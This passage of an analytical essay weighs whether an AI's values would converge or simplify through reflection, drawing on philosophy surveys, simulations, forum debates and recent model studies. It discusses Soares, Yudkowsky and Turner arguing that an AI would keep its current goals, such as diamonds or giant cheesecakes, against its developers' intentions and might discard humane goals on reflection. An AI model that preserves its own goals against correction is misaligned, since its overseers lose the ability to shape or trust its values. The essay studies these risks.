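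They add that people have so far done very little moral reflection. Two walkers who leave the same spot will still be near each other after ten metres whichever way they go, but may be far apart after a hundred miles. The analogy shows how people's values could diverge with more reflection, but it isn't evidence that they will, because it assumes that nothing draws the walkers towards the same place. Shared human psychology could draw people together, as could a moral truth that careful thinkers tend to discover. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that a moral truth might not help much, since it could be too alien to motivate the people who found it. If there is no moral truth, they think people who start from different values are unlikely to arrive at the same very specific ones.

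How much any remaining disagreement matters depends on what the agreement is for. Moorhouse and MacAskill set a high standard because they think only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the value that is possible, so even a small disagreement could lose much of it. Yudkowsky guessed that people would want CEV to give humanity "emergency first aid" and then leave them to decide their own future, which requires much less agreement. Moorhouse and MacAskill themselves think the most likely route to a very good future is for some people to converge and then trade and compromise with the rest.

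### What surveys and simulations can measure

Professional philosophers have reflected more than most people, and they have not converged on a moral theory. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) reports surveys of 931 of them in 2009 and 1,785 in 2020. No theory had a majority in either year, and the 2020 respondents divided fairly evenly between consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics. Consequentialism, which includes utilitarianism, judges acts by their results. Deontology holds that some acts are wrong even when their results are good, and virtue ethics starts from what a person of good character would do.

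The survey is weak evidence about ideal reflection, since philosophers have ordinary human limits and can advance their careers by disagreeing with each other. People who favour different theories may also agree about most actual cases. The survey's answer options often overlapped and left out possible views, as Bourget and Chalmers acknowledge in *Editors' thoughts*, so some respondents may have views that combine several theories.

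Computer simulations can remove some of these human limits. Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, used a model in which an imaginary reasoner considers seven sentences, each of which she can accept, reject or leave open. Valid arguments connect the sentences, so accepting some of them commits her to others. Starting from a set of commitments, she adjusts a theory and her commitments to each other in turn until nothing changes, and at each step she tries to maximize a score:

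score = 0.55 × account + 0.35 × systematicity + 0.10 × faithfulness

Account measures how well the theory fits her current commitments. Systematicity is high when a theory with few sentences implies many others, and faithfulness measures how close she has stayed to the commitments she began with. Systematicity and faithfulness are close to what Ngo calls simplicity and conservatism, and the model makes the trade-off between them explicit. But Freivogel chose the weights because they helped the simulated reasoners reach equilibrium, so they don't measure how much people care about either.

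Freivogel ran the model from 26,000 random starting points, in pairs with the same sentences and arguments. About half the runs reached a full equilibrium, in which theory and commitments matched exactly and no alternative scored higher. Of these, 77 per cent had only one possible endpoint. In the rest, the same reasoner could reach different endpoints depending on how she broke ties between equally good options.

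Different reasoners agreed less often. Of the 2,444 pairs in which each reasoner had exactly one endpoint, 648 (27 per cent) had the same one. But reflection did bring reasoners closer. The share of pairs whose commitments could be combined without contradiction rose from 7 per cent at the start to 31 per cent at the end. When Freivogel tried every possible starting point for 30 sets of arguments, typically about 870 of them led to a full equilibrium, but there were only about 22 different endpoints. Reflection in this model therefore eliminated most positions, but every sentence was still accepted at one or more endpoints and rejected at others.

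Freivogel suggests that systematicity explains the increase in agreement, because it leaves fewer theories worth adopting. This would count against the worry that simplification drives people apart, but his results for other weights only partly support his explanation. With faithfulness fixed at 0.10, raising the weight on systematicity from 0.20 to 0.35 left the share of compatible endpoints at 31 per cent. The share rose only when the weight reached 0.55, to 57 per cent, and the pairs in that simulation had also been compatible more often at the start.

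*Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) presents a rival model that gives less reason to expect convergence. In the model, groups of ten reasoners consider cases one at a time. Each reasoner has a rule, made up of a central example and a limit on how far other cases may differ from it. When her intuition about a case conflicts with the rule, she can drop the intuition, change the example, change the limit or come back to the case later. Reasoners who started with different rules finished with nearly ten different equilibria per group. Those who started with the same rule also tended to diverge, and did so more when they had intuitions about more of the cases. They reliably stayed close only when they also shared features such as the order of the cases and their habits for resolving conflicts.

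Freivogel's reasoner considers all seven sentences together and can revise any commitment, whereas Baumgaertner and Lassiter's can never reverse a verdict on a case, so her early choices restrict all the later ones. A mind that could consider every case together and reopen any of them should therefore depend less on the order in which it met them. Simplicity alone would not make such minds agree, since each of Baumgaertner and Lassiter's reasoners had a single rule from start to finish, and most groups still disagreed about what the rule should be.

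## Would what drives systematization in people also act on an AI?

Freivogel programmed his simulated reasoners to prefer simple theories by giving systematicity a weight of 0.35. Nobody sets such a weight in people, so something else makes some of them simplify their values. The argument from people to AI works only if the same thing, or something similar, would also act on an AI.

Thane Ruthenis doubts that a mind would simplify its values without some special reason. In a comment on *Value systematization*, he imagines an agent that cares about three things, X, Y and Z, and notices that a simpler value, W, would generate all three. He argues that the agent would still care about X, Y and Z and not about W. It might use W as a shortcut when it has to plan quickly, but it would check from time to time that W still served the other three. It would replace them for good only if its wish for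 simplicity outweighed everything else it cared about.

Ruthenis once thought training might create such a wish. Early in training, an AI has many habits, each of which earns reward only in certain situations. Once the AI can reason generally, no single habit is a good goal for its reasoning, but together they roughly indicate what training rewards. Training might therefore favour an AI that tries to work out what its habits are for and then pursues that. He still finds this story plausible, but also convoluted and unnecessary.

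Ngo replies that X, Y and Z are rarely as well defined as the objection assumes. Before Darwin, people saw that organisms were well fitted to their environments, but they mixed this idea up with their theology, and Darwin's theory changed the idea as well as explaining it. Similarly, someone who values honesty may have no settled view of what counts as lying until she has a broader account of why honesty matters. Ngo expects capable minds to notice when parts of their thinking don't make sense and to correct them.

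Ruthenis and Ngo tested this on an agent that wants one particular gear in a machine to turn once a minute. Ruthenis says that learning what the machine does gives the agent no reason to want anything else. Ngo asks what would happen if the gear repaired itself by gradually replacing its atoms, so that no clear line separated it from another gear. "The gear that moves the piston" might then be much easier to define, and the agent might come to value that instead. Ruthenis would say that the agent had only found out what it valued all along. The difference hardly matters to an AI's developers, since the change could surprise them either way.

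Another commenter asked why undefined cases need fixing, when people often follow whichever feeling is stronger at the moment. That probably depends on how many unfamiliar cases an agent meets. A person can add an exception when a hard case comes up, as Anna did. An AI that worked in many new settings would need a great many exceptions, and a broader value would settle most of these cases in advance. This is a good reason for an AI to use something like W, but W would be just as convenient if the AI treated it as a shortcut rather than a new value.

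Ruthenis thinks that people begin with shortcuts and then forget that they are shortcuts. We think about the world at different levels of detail, from individuals to groups to whole countries, and we need to know what our values imply at each level. He suggests a rule for translating them:

value of a high-level state = expected value of the detailed states that could underlie it

Someone who cares about her grandmother's happiness can judge a state of the world economy by how happy her grandmother would probably be in it. Many detailed values turn into the same broad one, so that liking Alice and liking Bob both become liking people. An ideal agent would remember that it cared about people in general only for the sake of Alice and Bob. But humans never stop learning their values from experience, and the more they reason on a large scale, the more the broad value takes over. Ngo accepts that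 this is probably part of why people systematize their values, though he thinks the need for well-defined values matters more.

Whether an AI would forget in this way depends on how it learns. If its developers stopped training it, a shortcut could remain just a shortcut. But Ngo describes a process that could have the same effect as human forgetting, in which an AI reasons about how to trade off its goals in a new situation and further training then builds its conclusions into the network.

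### Causes that may be specific to people

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI and ethics, suggested four other causes in the same discussion, and said he wasn't sure how any of them applied to AI. One is that people have to put their values into words before they can reason explicitly about them, and such reasoning in humans can't handle much complexity. An AI could work with a far longer list of values, so this cause should be weaker, but it might not disappear. Ngo imagines a training scheme that rewards an AI for accurately describing its intentions before it acts. The AI might learn to favour intentions that are quick to describe and justify.

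Two of Dai's causes are social. Moral philosophers gain status by proposing theories that are simple and fit many intuitions. In everyday life, people compete to show that they have the values their community approves of, which is easier when those values are simple to state. An AI has no career to advance, but its training may depend on approval from people who rate its answers. If these raters prefer one clear principle to an untidy list of considerations, their ratings could have a similar effect, at least on how the AI talks.

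Dai's remaining suggestion is that people apply to morality a preference for simplicity that works well when they form beliefs. Carlsmith describes moral philosophers as fitting a curve to their intuitions, as though the intuitions were imperfect data about true principles, and asks why anyone would do this if it didn't lead towards an objective moral truth. An AI that had learned to look for simple explanations in science could also apply that preference to morality, whether or not doing so is a mistake.

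Kaj Sotala, who writes about psychology and AI, thinks that the instinct to systematize morality is particular to modern, educated Westerners. He quotes the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who told people stories about acts that broke a taboo but harmed nobody. In one, a man has sex with a dead chicken before eating it. Of the twelve groups in Haidt's study, only students at the University of Pennsylvania had a majority (73 per cent) who tolerated this. They were as likely as anyone else to say that seeing such acts would bother them, but they often set the feeling aside because nobody was hurt. A few blocks away, Haidt interviewed working-class adults outside a McDonald's, and many were baffled that he asked why it was wrong.

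The students kept a broad principle when a case went against it, whereas the participants in Horne and colleagues' experiment came to doubt theirs after considering the surgeon case. So people sometimes reason the way Ngo describes, but how often seems to depend heavily on their background. Haidt's comparison can't show that education was the cause, because the students differed from the other groups in many ways. Some students also appealed to the man's rights, which is a different principle from avoiding harm.

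If culture is the main cause, we can learn little about minds in general from people's tendency to systematize. An AI might still acquire that tendency, because educated people wrote much of the text that language models learn from. But that text also includes objections to utilitarianism and the work of philosophers who defend having many values, and it is hard to say which of these an AI would adopt.

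### Differences in how an AI learns

Some pressures towards simplicity come from how developers train neural networks. Gradient descent, the standard method, improves a network's performance by repeatedly making small changes to its internal numbers, or weights. It tends to find simple solutions, and developers often strengthen this tendency with techniques such as weight decay, which penalizes large weights. Ngo compares value systematization to "grokking", in which a network becomes much better at new examples as training continues long after it seems to have stopped improving on its training examples. The usual explanation is that the network has replaced a complicated solution with a simpler one that generalizes.

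This bias may simplify an AI's values, but the human case is poor evidence that it will. As Ruthenis points out, people seem to systematize their values by doing moral philosophy, not through anything like gradient descent. A network with simple weights also needn't have simple values. Ngo would prefer to measure simplicity in a network's circuits, the parts that carry out particular computations, but he leaves open how.

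Training also produces conservatism. Gradient descent changes a network gradually, and earlier layers can be harder to alter than later ones, so values stored there may last longer. Developers may also deliberately make a model more conservative, because one whose core values often shifted would be unreliable. Ngo expects early general-purpose AIs to be more conservative than people. Human brains have tighter limits on size and learn from less data, so they have a greater need for simple ideas to achieve the same abilities.

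For this reason, he doubts that an AI would end up wanting only to fill the universe with some tiny molecular pattern. Its earlier self would have found that goal alien and resisted it. He also doubts that such a goal would be especially simple for an AI that thinks in terms of people and societies as well as molecules. "Maximizing power" might be about as simple, and "maximizing human flourishing" not much more complicated.

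One commenter thought Ngo's account described what training does to an AI better than what would happen if the AI could modify itself. People can't rewrite their own brains, which limits how far they can act on a conclusion about what they should value. Another commenter pointed out that, depending on the settings, a round of further training can change a model far more or far less than a day of reading changes an adult. Even an AI that reasoned exactly as a person does could therefore change its values much more in one step.

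### Would an AI's values survive its own reflection?

Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Alex Turner disagreed about this when they discussed Turner's sketch of how to train an AI to value diamonds. The AI would start by walking up to a diamond and progress to winning simulated chess games and solving hard mazes, and it would receive a reward near a diamond each time it succeeded. Soares doubted that it would learn to value diamonds in particular, rather than glittering stones or being close to a diamond. He also expected it to pick up goals connected with thinking, such as understanding the world.

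Even if it did value diamonds, Soares argued, the outcome of reflection would depend on how it resolved its inner conflicts. In his human example, most people probably couldn't kill a hundred thousand others one after another, but a person can still drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who notices this inconsistency may decide to care more about people she can't see, or may decide that the people in front of her deserve no more concern than distant ones. The stronger feeling doesn't always determine the outcome. A person may greatly enjoy mocking her opponents and feel only slightly uneasy about it, yet stop after thinking it over.

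Turner agreed that reflection was sensitive in some ways, but thought that an AI would protect its strong values. An AI that mainly wants diamonds won't adopt an unrelated goal, because it can foresee that doing so would lead to fewer diamonds. On his view, one way a value can disappear is by directly opposing other powerful values, as enjoying mockery opposes kindness. If values only compete for resources, an AI can divide the resources between them. One that wanted both diamonds and staples could use some comets for diamonds and others for staples.

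A third participant suggested that the values most closely tied to reflection would have an advantage. A wish to do science or gain power helps direct an AI's planning, so it would be active when the AI first examined its own mind. Something like a person's urge to eat ice cream would seem to the AI like an arbitrary impulse to plan around. If so, a value is protected under Turner's argument only when it has some influence over the choice. Shard theory itself implies that honesty could be at risk if an AI had learned it only in conversations with users and was now redesigning itself with no user present.

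In *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Soares and Yudkowsky argue that an AI would use its current preferences to decide what to prefer in future, just as people do. Evolution shaped human brains to spread genes, but people who reflect on their lives don't conclude that they should spend all their time at sperm or egg donor clinics. An AI that understood exactly what its developers had wanted, they argue, would have no more reason to adopt that goal than people have to devote their lives to spreading their genes. If it wanted to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall, it would see that keeping this goal would lead to more of them.

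This is an argument against convergence with human values, and it would apply equally to an AI with one value or with hundreds. But in one of their examples, an AI does lose a value. It might start with an impulse towards curiosity, realize it could calculate which information was worth having, and remove the impulse. People tend to be fond of their curiosity and keep it. They can even gain values through attachment, as when someone who has driven the same route to the supermarket a hundred times misses it after moving house. Soares and Yudkowsky don't expect an AI to have these attachments by default. In *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, another page of the supplement, they warn that reflection might undo any progress towards humane goals "in an afternoon".

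Turner's point about self-protection counts against this if the humane goals are strong, because the AI would then see losing them as a harm. Soares and Yudkowsky think developers are unlikely to give an AI humane goals that strong. The disagreement is therefore mostly about what training puts into an AI, and only partly about what reflection does to it afterwards.

### Evidence from current models

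Most tests of current models measure whether their choices fit together, which is a question about coherence. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They put the options in both orders, and then gave each outcome an average score (μ) and a measure of how much the score varied (σ), so as to predict the model's choices as well as possible:

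P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Φ converts the gap between the scores into a probability. If a model preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores would fit its preferences well. More capable models had firmer preferences and fewer of these cycles, and in the largest models less than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle.

This suggests that coherence increases with scale, but it doesn't show whether values become simpler. A model with forty values and settled views about how to trade them off could fit the formula perfectly. The comparison is also between different models, so it doesn't show any model changing its values by reflecting. To detect simplification, researchers would need cases like the police officer at Anna's door, where an agent with one broad value acts differently from an agent with two.

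Even the finding about coherence has not held up well. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar argue in *Incoherent Values?* (2026) that fitting scores to a fixed list of choices is too easy a test. A model that prefers a clean river to a new library, for example, should also prefer an even cleaner river to the same library. They took 100 of the original outcomes, wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable, and compared every version with 30 other statements. A model passed a comparison if it never chose a better version less often than a worse one. The table shows the share of comparisons that three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed.

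| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The largest model did worse than the middle one, so coherence did not rise consistently with scale. The test is strict in that a single small dip counts as a failure, but lenient in that a model that rejected all seven versions every time would pass.

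Models of every size became more coherent when they could reason before answering, but again, the result is no evidence that they relied on fewer values. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that telling philosophers to reflect did not make them less affected by the order of the dilemmas. Reflection may therefore do more for models' consistency than for people's, although the two tests measure different kinds of consistency.

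Other studies find that the stability of models' answers varies with the subject. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that four large models ranked films in much the same order however the question was worded, with average correlations between 0.84 and 0.88. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) tested 30 models on choices between options at different times. For periods of one to five years, models from several families changed their answer more than half the time when the two options swapped places.

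*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) offers a tentative explanation for this kind of variation. A model's choices are stable when it can commit to a single norm, such as maximizing the expected amount of good. When several norms could apply, it picks one anew each time, and small changes in wording can change which one. If this is right, current models resemble Anna when she decides case by case and would hide her friend on Monday but not on Tuesday. A demand for consistency could then encourage simplification, because following one norm everywhere would remove the instability. But a fixed rule about which norm applies where would also remove it, and the study doesn't show models moving towards either.

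Stated preferences may also have little to do with what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) offered models rewards for better work, using outcomes the models had said they preferred. They conclude that coherent preferences in forced choices are not evidence that those preferences motivate the model elsewhere. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) comes closer to testing reflection. Models said which of ten basic values they would encourage when advising a user, then wrote advice both immediately and after four steps of reasoning. According to the study's subtitle, reasoning "fails to align values and actions". Kulveit similarly doubted whether people who call themselves utilitarians act on their stated values.

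When models argue with each other, the reasons they give can change. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), models debated who was to blame in a dispute, and those that reached the same verdict also came to appeal to more similar values. Some models that changed their verdict took up values that only their opponent had raised. This convergence happened within a single conversation, and such convergence can add values to a model's list as easily as remove them.

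In the constitution it published for its model Claude in January 2026, Anthropic hopes that Claude will reach a reflective equilibrium in which it endorses the values the document describes. Claude could do this by stably endorsing many separate values. Anthropic also acknowledges that Claude's agreement is weak evidence that the values are right, because training on the document helps produce that agreement. *On the incoherence of pure self-creation* quotes a similar answer from Claude to a user who asked about the document that shaped its character. Claude said it could not determine whether its endorsement was "itself a product of training".
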